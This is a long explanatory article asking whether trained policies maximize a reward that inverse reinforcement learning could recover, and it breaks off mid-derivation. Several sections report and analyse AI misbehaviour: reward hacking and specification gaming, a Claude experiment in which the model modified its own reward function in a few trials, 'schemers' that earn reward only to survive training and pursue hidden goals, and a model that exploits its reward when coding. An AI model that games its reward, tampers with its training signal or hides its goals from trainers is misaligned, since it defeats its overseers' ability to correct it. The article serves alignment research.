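# Do trained policies maximize any reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could recover?

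## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about a policy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to situations, and IRL looks for one that gives the observed behaviour a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Rudolf Kalman asked a similar inverse question in control theory in 1964, when he considered whether one could recover a cost function from an optimal controller. Economists have also long inferred people's preferences from their choices over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

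*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats Russell's earlier definition of the task as determining the reward function "that an agent is optimizing". This definition assumes that the agent is optimizing some reward function. That is a mild assumption about a taxi driver on the way to an address, but it may be false of a trained neural network. The network might instead have many habits, each triggered by some feature of the situation, that no single reward function describes.

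### States, actions and rewards

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees which side it is on, then moves left or right. The *state* is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, which here is the side the cheese is on. The *action* is the mouse's move. A *policy* gives a probability for each action in each state, so a trained network that takes in a situation and outputs action probabilities is a policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to states, or to states and actions. In this example, the reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

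When a task takes more than one move, the *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, and *discounting* shrinks the later ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the mouse can have either a crumb worth 1 now or a block worth 2 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the block is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, and the mouse should walk. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 0.25, and the mouse should eat the crumb. Inferring the mouse's preferences from its choice therefore requires knowing γ, and also how actions change the state. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that none of the standard IRL models is robust to an error in either. States, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the discount factor and the reward together make up a *Markov decision process*, the usual setting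 for IRL.

An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return of all policies. In the one-move example it always goes to the cheese and earns 1. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so it is not optimal. It can still be *soft-optimal*. A soft-optimal policy takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

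Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and β sets how strongly the policy favours the better action. At β = 0 the mouse chooses either move with equal probability, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that the mouse that chooses the better move with probability 0.8 is soft-optimal at β = log 2. The two moves then have weights of 2 and ½, which gives odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.8 for the better move.

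In tasks with more than one step, soft optimality comes in two versions. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy weighs each action by the return it would bring if every later choice were optimal. A policy that is optimal for *maximum causal entropy* gets a bonus at every step for keeping its choices random, and it counts future bonuses when weighing an action. The two versions are the same when there is only one step. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that the observed policy is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or optimal for causal entropy. The paper calls such an assumption a *behavioural model*.

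### Three ways to work backwards

A reward function *rationalizes* a policy when the policy is optimal, or soft-optimal, for it. Every policy has at least one such reward, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. IRL methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit and in how much imperfection they allow in the behaviour.

Ng and Russell assume "observed, optimal behavior". If the analyst knows the policy and the environment, the requirement that no alternative action beat the policy's own becomes a set of linear inequalities on the reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, so Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the policy beats inferior alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find quickly by linear programming. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applies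 the margin to whole policies. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Its algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Ng and Russell's method strictly requires the policy to be optimal, and a policy that mixes two actions can be optimal only if both are worth the same. For the 0.8 mouse, the only rewards that meet this requirement value getting the cheese and missing it equally. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimize a reward. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are the expert's own.

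Brian Ziebart's maximum entropy methods model the demonstrator as imperfect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that margin methods struggle when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They look instead for the most random distribution over behaviour whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. The solution has the soft-optimal form, and the multipliers that enforce the match serve as the reward weights. If the only feature is +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time yields a weight of log 2 on cheese. Ziebart's later causal version counts only the randomness in the actions. Counting the randomness in the world as well had biased the earlier model toward risky behaviour. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum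 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method treats the demonstrator as maximizing return plus an entropy bonus, so that suboptimal actions count as random mistakes. It therefore assumes that the demonstrator's errors are random, and rarer the more they reduce return. If a demonstrator makes the same serious mistake every time, this assumption fails, and the method will fit the reward weights as if the mistake were a preference.

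Ramachandran and Amir replace the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. The analyst starts with a prior and updates it on each observed action, whose likelihood is proportional to exp(α · Q*). Q* is the return that follows if all later choices are optimal, and α expresses confidence in the agent's skill. The paper explicitly assumes that the agent is "attempting to maximize" its total reward and that its policy does not change over time. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten. Let α be log 2, and allow three equally likely reward functions: +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the reverse, and indifference. The posterior probability is about 87 per cent for a preference for cheese, 13 per cent for indifference, and almost zero for aversion. All the probability goes to these three reward functions because the calculation includes no hypothesis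 that the mouse has no reward function and simply follows a rule. Later work comparing "agents" with "devices" was meant to fill this gap. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. If the optimal policy is fully known and the prior puts most rewards close to zero, the most probable reward is the one their algorithm returns.

### From human experts to trained networks

These assumptions suited the people studied in the early papers. Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. Competent drivers trade off following distance, speed, pedestrians and choice of lane every day, but could not write down the weights. Researchers who collect such demonstrations choose people who are good at the task, and they already know that drivers want to arrive somewhere. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from the fitting,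 their model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, a modest gain over the 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a much larger later application, in which researchers fitted a route-preference reward to 110 million Google Maps trips, and reports that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

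Even for people, the assumption is an approximation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that the relation between human preferences and behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models, and they prove that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that the assumption of strict optimality tolerates no misspecification, while the assumption of Boltzmann rationality tolerates a good deal.

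Researchers accept the risk because the assumption helps IRL generalize. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes expert optimality as a prior over policies, which lets IRL extend an expert's behaviour to unseen states much better than directly copying the policy does. For example, demonstrations of driving on twenty roads are little help in predicting how the driver will behave on a new road unless the driver has the same goals there. The benefit depends on the assumption being roughly true. If the demonstrator has no stable reward, the method will still extrapolate from one, and its predictions will be just as confident.

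Ramachandran and Amir give an agent trained by reinforcement learning as an example of a suitable expert. In their experiments, they trained simulated agents in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states and stopped a little before convergence. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. In worlds this small, a theorem supports treating such agents as experts. Rawat and Rust explain that the estimates converge to the true optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate.

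A large network meets only a small fraction of the situations it could face, and it uses the same parameters for all of them, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on how its training generalizes. Convergence results for deep versions of Q-learning exist, but the one that Rawat and Rust cite needs the further assumption that the network can represent the true values. A high score in training is good evidence that a policy does well in situations like those in training, but much weaker evidence that it is near-optimal elsewhere, for the training reward or any other. A network also doesn't come with the background knowledge that makes near-optimality a safe assumption for a taxi driver. A claim of near-optimality therefore needs an argument in each case, and how strong that argument must be depends on what it means for a policy to maximize a reward.

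### Three meanings of "maximizes a reward"

The weakest meaning is an *existence claim*, which says that some reward function in a stated class rationalizes the policy. The *reward class* is the set of reward functions that the analyst allows, and it depends on which variables the reward may use. If the reward may depend on the action, the claim is very easy to satisfy. Rawat and Rust's recipe fits observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities. For the 0.8 mouse, the reward is −0.22 for moving towards the cheese and −1.61 for moving away, and a soft-optimal mouse with β = 1 then moves towards the cheese exactly 80 per cent of the time. The recipe works just as well for a mouse that moves left four times in five wherever the cheese is. Such a reward is *degenerate*, meaning that it rewards the policy for whatever the policy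 does.

A *prediction claim* is stronger. It holds when a compact reward function predicts the policy's behaviour in new situations better than a direct description of its habits does. Suppose a wall stands between the mouse and the cheese, and the only way round begins with a step away from the cheese. The cheese reward predicts that the mouse will take the detour. But a mouse whose whole policy is to step towards the stronger smell will push against the wall, even though on the open grid it behaved exactly like a mouse that wants cheese and the +1/−1 reward rationalized its moves perfectly. The existence claim held for this mouse's behaviour on the open grid, but the prediction claim fails. An analyst could fit its behaviour at the wall with a reward for every step towards a stronger smell, but that reward only restates the habit and predicts nothing that the habit did not. A habit like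 this, triggered by some feature of the situation, is a *contextual heuristic*.

Economists are familiar with the gap between fitting past behaviour and predicting new behaviour, since they often want to forecast choices under government policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict the effect of lower rates. This requires the right reward because, as Rawat and Rust show, rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward good enough for imitation in the current environment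 may be useless for prediction in another. A policy has a *coherent objective* when a single reward function, in a stated class and fixed across situations, correctly predicts its behaviour in new environments.

The *mechanism claim* is that the network represents an objective internally and chooses actions by their effect on it. Prediction can succeed even when this claim is false. If a trainer drills a mouse on several thousand small mazes until it has memorized the right turns in each, an observer who has watched ten of them could predict the rest from the cheese reward, which is far shorter than the list of turns. Yet the mouse never compares one outcome with another. The mechanism claim can also hold while prediction fails. A mouse that plans its route to the cheese using a badly wrong map is acting on an objective, but an observer with the correct map will keep predicting the wrong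 turns. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the mechanism claim holds. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

Whether trained policies maximize a reward therefore depends on whether the claim is about existence, prediction or mechanism, and each needs different evidence. Existence can be settled mathematically, and with a wide enough reward class the answer is nearly always yes. Prediction depends on the particular policy and the range of situations, and can be tested by fitting a reward in some situations and checking it in others. Behaviour is at best indirect evidence of mechanism, because the memorizing mouse and the planning mouse can take the same path through every maze, so testing that claim requires examining how the network computes its choice.

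## Does training on a reward make a policy pursue a target?

Reinforcement learning can increase the reward a network collects without giving the network the aim of getting reward, or any aim. People usually expect a trained network to maximize a reward because the algorithm repeatedly changed it to collect more. Whether training produces such an aim depends on how the algorithm uses the reward.

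### One step of policy-gradient training

Developers train large language models, and many game-playing systems, with *policy-gradient* methods. Let θ stand for the network's weights and τ for an episode, meaning one run of states and actions from start to finish. The trainer wants to raise the expected return:

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) · R(τ)

Here p_θ(τ) is the probability of the episode under the current weights, and R(τ) is its return. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇p equals p · ∇log p, the gradient of J is an average over episodes:

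∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of terms: the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. Nobody can average over every possible episode, so the trainer runs a few and treats each as an estimate:

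θ ← θ + η · R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

The learning rate η scales the step. The term ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely in that state. The reward only multiplies this direction, so a larger reward makes the step longer and a negative one reverses it.

Take the mouse that must choose left or right to find cheese, and suppose that in training a lamp always hangs above the cheese. The mouse's policy has one weight for the smell of cheese and one for the light:

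P(left) = σ(w_smell · x_smell + w_lamp · x_lamp), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Each input x is +1 if the smell or the light comes from the left and −1 if it comes from the right. Both weights start at zero, so the mouse goes left half the time. In the first episode, the cheese and the lamp are on the left, the mouse goes left, and the trainer records a reward of +1. The gradient of log P(left) is (1 − P(left)) times each input, or 0.5 for both weights. With η = 1, both weights rise from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of going left with this layout rises from 0.5 to σ(1), or 0.73.

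The reward appears once, in the trainer's code, and affects the mouse only by changing the two weights. The policy never receives it as an input. A reward of +2 would have raised each weight by 1 and the probability to 0.88, but a reward of +1 with twice the learning rate would have produced the same network.

If the cheese is on the left and the lamp is on the right, the two inputs cancel and the mouse chooses at random. More training in the original layout doesn't help, because the two weights always receive the same update. After a thousand episodes, the mouse finds the cheese more than 99.9 per cent of the time in training but still chooses at random when the lamp and the cheese are apart. The training reward counts only cheese, so it doesn't predict this behaviour, but a reward that gives equal points for cheese and lamplight does. The example shows that a policy's objective can differ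 from the training reward, not that the policy has no objective.

### Turner's argument

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that trained policies do not, in general, optimize reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical signal, and he thought many experts had taken this as a description of the trained agent. In his view, a reward function is better understood as a reinforcement schedule, which determines what kinds of computation training builds into the network, than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

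Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A person whose task is to eat pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward with no pizza over the pizza with no reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. Calling an agent a reward optimizer is therefore a claim that one particular reward predicts its behavior.

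Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at the time, which are presumably those for recognizing trash, reaching for it, and carrying it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. Thoughts about getting reward have not led to reward in the past, so training has not strengthened them. A robot that wants trash in bins also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

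Turner rejects the argument that training must produce agents that care about the score because it keeps whatever scores well. By the same reasoning, he replies, evolution should have produced people who pursue genetic fitness, since it selected for fitness, but it did not. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In the mouse's training, the lamp accompanies reward in the same way that the color red does here.

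Another objection appeals to the convergence theorems for agents that keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He compares such an agent to a person whose learning process forced them to cross the world for cocaine because the drug would be extremely rewarding. People can avoid trying the drug, and so never learn to seek it.

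The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that aims at it. It doesn't show how often selection fails to produce that aim, and Turner's claim was about the likely outcome, with exceptions. He thought capable agents would probably value reward to some degree, as some people do. He also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-directed thinking across all of them, while each task strengthened its own habits only within that task. Later work on selection has mostly been about this possibility.

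Turner's argument does not by itself show that IRL has no single reward to recover. His robot has an objective, which is to get trash into bins. His explanation of why it would leave the button alone depends on the robot foreseeing that pressing it would lead to less trash in bins. An IRL method that allowed rewards for the location of trash might recover that objective and predict the robot's behavior well. The conclusion that there is no single reward would also require the claim that training leaves many separate habits.

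### Many habits instead of one goal

In *shard theory*, Turner and Quintin Pope claim that each update strengthens the computations that were active when the reward came, mostly for situations like the current one. Over many episodes, the network accumulates heuristics that influence its decisions in particular contexts. A *shard* is a group of these heuristics that grew out of similar rewarded episodes and becomes active in similar situations. Turner's robot might have a rule such as "if the trash detector responds near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine", along with others for stairs, doors and people. Its behaviour at any moment depends on which rules are active and how strongly.

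A collection of shards can still behave like a reward maximizer. If each shard pushes towards some outcome with a steady strength, a reward that is a weighted sum of those outcomes describes the whole collection, as the equal reward for cheese and lamplight described the mouse. This description fails when what triggers a shard has nothing to do with the outcome. Imagine a robot that picks up every can it sees but never goes back for one it passed an hour ago, although it remembers where the can is. A robot maximizing a reward for cans in bins would go back. A reward for picking up cans in view fits the behavior, but only restates the habit. Shard theory also allows for shards that plan, so a policy can pursue a goal in some situations and follow fixed routines in others.

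In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends a similar vocabulary for large language models, reasoning that language that corresponds to how training works may describe them better. The proposal concerns terminology, and whether real networks consist of such patterns is an empirical question.

Some relevant measurements come from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They define a *trait* as any measurable property of a model's behaviour, whether or not the reward depends on it. If s is 1 for outputs that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, then one update changes the average level T of the trait by

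ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. In the mouse's first update, ω is 1.46 for going left and 0.54 for going right. The covariance with "moves towards the lamp" is 0.23, which equals the rise from 0.5 to 0.73. The tendency to follow the lamp grew as fast as the tendency to follow the cheese, although the reward depends only on the cheese.

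Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Except in runs without hints, each prompt said that another person had suggested a certain answer. These hints were right 10 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The researchers tested every model on questions with wrong hints. By the end of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, were almost unaffected.

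The reward function was the same in every run, so it can't explain the difference. Repeating the hint beats a random guess among four options when the hint is right half the time, but not when it is right a quarter of the time. It seems likely that the model learned a contextual heuristic, relying on the hint where that was easier than doing the sum. Always repeating a hint that is right half the time earns half the available reward, while doing the arithmetic earns all of it. The model was small and trained for only 100 updates, so longer training might have removed the habit.

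### Algorithms that plan

Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods that have no model of the environment, as he stated in a note added in 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Steven Byrnes have objected that other algorithms do compute and compare expected rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible continuations before each move. A network estimates the game's result from each position the search reaches, and the program prefers moves that lead to good estimates. The mechanism claim is true of AlphaZero by construction, since the program represents winning as an objective and picks moves by their expected effect on that objective.

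AlphaZero is still not a clear case of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its search covers only legal moves, so it never has to choose between winning and getting a higher recorded score. Turner did not expect tree search over a network's evaluations to produce reward optimization. He did expect it of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing the actions that maximize expected reward, and he suggested that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation is search done at decision time. The objection is stronger on the question of whether a policy has any objective at all, because a program that searches for wins has a coherent objective, whatever one calls the number it was trained on.

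DeepMind's Dreamer is a less obvious case. It learns a model of its environment, including a predictor of reward, and trains a policy on episodes simulated with that model. When it acts, the policy maps the situation to an action without searching. The reward predictor is part of training, so the resulting policy could be as habitual as any other. Language models are also hard to classify. Developers often train them with a plain policy gradient, but a model that writes out its reasoning before acting can compare outcomes in the text, and training will strengthen such reasoning if it leads to reward.

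### Longer training and reward-aware models

Another reply is that training should eventually remove habits that reduce reward. In the mouse example, one episode can remove the lamp's influence on the policy. Suppose that after the mouse's first episode, with both weights at 0.5, the trainer separates the lamp from the cheese for one episode. If the mouse goes to the cheese, the update raises the smell weight to 1 and lowers the lamp weight to 0. If it goes to the lamp and receives −1, the update is the same.

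This pressure acts only on behaviour that occurs in training and changes the reward. In the original layout, following the lamp doesn't reduce the reward, so no amount of training removes it. The updates also shrink as performance improves. GRPO, the method that Soubki and colleagues used, compares several answers to the same question and makes no update from that question when they all earn the same reward. A policy that always succeeds in training therefore stops changing, whatever habits produced the success. In one condition of the hint experiment, half the hints were wrong, so training did penalize the habit of following them. The habit grew anyway, because it earned reward often enough compared with what the model could otherwise do.

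Turner has withdrawn part of his 2022 argument because it overlooked pretrained language models. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent at that stage would not yet have a concept of reward. This is plausible for a robot that starts from random weights. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, graders and AI systems that seek reward. If it sometimes reasons about what will score well, and the answer then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning, just as updates strengthened trash-grabbing in the robot.

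### Turner's reassessment and his predictions

In a later reassessment, Turner responded to the many readers who thought his argument was refuted when language models began to exploit flaws in their tests. He distinguished two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task as scored, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. He regards the reward hacking observed so far as almost entirely specification gaming.

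He still holds that reward is not by definition the target of a trained agent, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that primarily optimize their reward signal. The last claim is an empirical prediction. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

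A rate that low is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for the reward signal, at least in a model that understood the opportunity. It is little evidence for or against milder forms of reward optimization, because a model that chose the answers it expected the grader to like might never touch the reward code. Turner concedes this, and says that nobody knows how to test reliably for the motive behind an action. Even when a model mentions reward in its written reasoning, it may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in the training text, or treating reward as a step towards some other goal.

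He now thinks reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may learn from their reading that clever AI systems seek reward and then act accordingly. He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously, and has published two predictions with criteria for settling them. The first comes out against him if someone publishes a result in which an RL-trained system meets all of these conditions:

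- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the completed task over the completed task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward and no demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

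The second prediction, about the cause, is resolved against him only if the first is and there is also evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on what the model has read about AI. That evidence could be a replication in a model that had never seen text about AI, or a credible analysis that traced the behaviour to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

No result that meets the first set of conditions seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so neither of Turner's predictions has been contradicted. The closest is work with OpenAI in which Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo's work also measured whether a model sides with its grader or with someone else, rather than whether it interferes with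 the reward signal. Even a clear result would settle only part of the question, because a system that failed Turner's test might consistently pursue some other objective or have no single objective.

### What training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat reward-seeking, other goals and bundles of habits as competitors under the same selection process. They analyse *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how much action probabilities would change without it, and training gives more influence to patterns whose actions lead to reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. This definition can describe any behaviour, because the result can always be the action itself. Mallen and Shlegeris accept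 this because it lets them describe rote habits and long-term goals in one framework, and they do not claim that the network contains any structure resembling a motive.

They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward. A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward, or something closely tied to keeping its influence after training. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and earns reward because it must survive training to pursue that goal. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests, pleasing the scoring model and closing brackets, whose combined effect happens to be optimal. All three could write the same code throughout training. An IRL method given only that code could not distinguish them, and there might be no compact reward function that describes a kludge.

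The main argument for a general motivation is that it can work on unfamiliar tasks, where narrow habits formed elsewhere may be useless. A policy that works out what will earn reward can succeed on such a task at once, and training on each new task then strengthens this general pattern again. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general regularities of text instead of memorizing every passage. A general motivation may also take fewer parameters to store than a long list of habits.

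A rough calculation shows how training on more kinds of task can favour reasoning about reward over local habits. Suppose training contains 100,000 successful episodes, and that reasoning about reward produces 1 per cent of the successes while local habits produce the rest. If there is only one kind of task, training reinforces the habit 99,000 times and the reasoning 1,000 times. If the episodes are split evenly among 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own habit, training reinforces each habit only 99 times but still reinforces the reasoning 1,000 times. The reasoning is reinforced more than any single habit once the number of kinds of task exceeds roughly one divided by the reasoning's share of successes. This calculation assumes that habits don't transfer between tasks, that the reasoning transfers perfectly, and that the shares stay fixed.

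*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post, studies this competition with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is approximately a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, as in the simple count. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers test qualitative arguments about selection, like the one from new situations, against measurements. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

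Training might still favour habits over pursuing a target, for several reasons. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motivation for each would be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris add that habits are faster than reasoning about consequences, and that training may favour speed. The starting policy also matters, because under a policy gradient the expected push on a behaviour is proportional to how often the policy already produces it. Of two equally rewarded behaviours, one that occurs 10 per cent of the time initially gets ten times the push of one that occurs 1 per cent of the time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer". Finally, a model that gets caught and penalized a few times early in training for one way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

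Real training therefore probably stops short of the optimum and produces a mixture of behaviours. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried some kinds of cheating that would earn more reward, and that their behaviour stays close to what they learned in pretraining. They also cite a model that Anthropic researchers trained to study the problem, which tries to exploit the reward when it writes code but behaves as intended in conversation. A single reward function could describe that model only if it took the type of task as an input. The more such inputs an analyst has to add, the closer the reward function comes to a list of the model's habits.

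If varied training does favour a general motivation, that doesn't determine which one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and they can lead to different choices outside training. For example, two models that have behaved identically so far could respond differently if developers, as a test, openly offer high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, but a model motivated to keep its influence would decline because it would expect the developers to remove the tendency to accept if they saw it.

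*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up of May 2026, names reflection and deliberation as the most important omission from these models. A system that thought about its own motives and noticed that its habits conflicted might settle on one objective that no part of its training had specifically favoured. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that, without such reflection, the pressure towards coherent behaviour applies only to situations that occur in training, testing and deployment. A policy could be consistent across all of those and still have no single objective that covers the rest.

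## Is there always some reward that a policy maximizes?

If the reward can be any function of the state and the action, practically every policy maximizes some reward. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal. To single out one policy, an analyst can use a reward that gives one point for the action the policy takes in each state and nothing for any other action. If a mouse always turns left, this reward gives its policy a higher score than any other. Cao and colleagues use both rewards to illustrate how ill-posed the IRL problem is.

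Neither reward helps an observer. The constant reward is compatible with any behaviour, and writing down the one-point reward requires already knowing what the policy does in every state. The one-point reward also works only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. A policy that mixes two actions, as the 0.8 mouse does, is strictly optimal only when both actions have the same value, so a non-trivial reward can fit it only under soft optimality.

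### The existence theorem

Cao and colleagues proved that under soft optimality the mixed policies have rewards too. Take a policy π that gives every action some positive probability in every state, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. The policy is then soft-optimal for the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the states that action a may lead to, and γ is the discount factor. λ sets the size of the entropy bonus, so a larger λ means more random choices. It corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formula for soft optimality. For each choice of v there is exactly one such reward, and v is the value function under that reward, which is the expected return from each state onwards, including the entropy bonuses.

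The proof starts from the formula for a soft-optimal policy, which takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. If V equals v, substituting the formula for f leaves only log π(a|s) in the exponent, so the probability is π(a|s). Cao and colleagues prove that V equals v by showing that the largest gap between them is at most γ times itself, which is possible only if the gap is zero.

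The simplest case has one state and two actions, which the policy takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 1 and v = 0, the formula reduces to Rawat and Rust's recipe, and the rewards are log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and log 0.1 ≈ −2.303. With v = 10 and γ = 0.9, both rewards rise by 1, to 0.895 and −1.303. The difference between them is still 2.197, so the policy is the same.

With more than one state, the choice of v can change how we expect the policy to behave in a new environment. Suppose a mouse chooses between a left door and a right door, stays for good in the room it enters, and goes left nine times in ten. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is −0.105 for choosing the left door, −2.303 for choosing the right door, and zero for being in either room. If v is instead 4.394 (twice the logarithm of 9) for the left room and zero elsewhere, the reward is −2.303 for choosing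 either door and 2.197 for every step spent in the left room. Both rewards fit the observed behaviour equally well, but they lead to different predictions if somebody swaps the rooms. Under the first, the mouse should still usually go left, and under the second, it should usually go right.

The analyst has this freedom because a reward function contains more numbers than the policy determines. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The analyst can freely choose the remaining 100, which are the values of v, one for each state.

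The theorem's conditions exclude very little. It requires finite numbers of states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. A mouse that alternates between left and right in the same place meets the last condition if the analyst includes its previous move in the state. For a language model, the state can be all the text so far. The model's final layer also gives every next token a positive probability, so the theorem applies. With no restriction on the reward class, the existence claim is therefore true of these networks however they were trained, so it is no evidence either way about whether they pursue anything.

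### Rewards on outcomes alone

The claim gains content when the analyst narrows the reward class. Consider a chooser who faces two of three options at a time and takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.9. A natural restriction is that the reward may depend only on the outcome, so that A is worth the same whether the alternative is B or C. With λ = 1, soft optimality then requires

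log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

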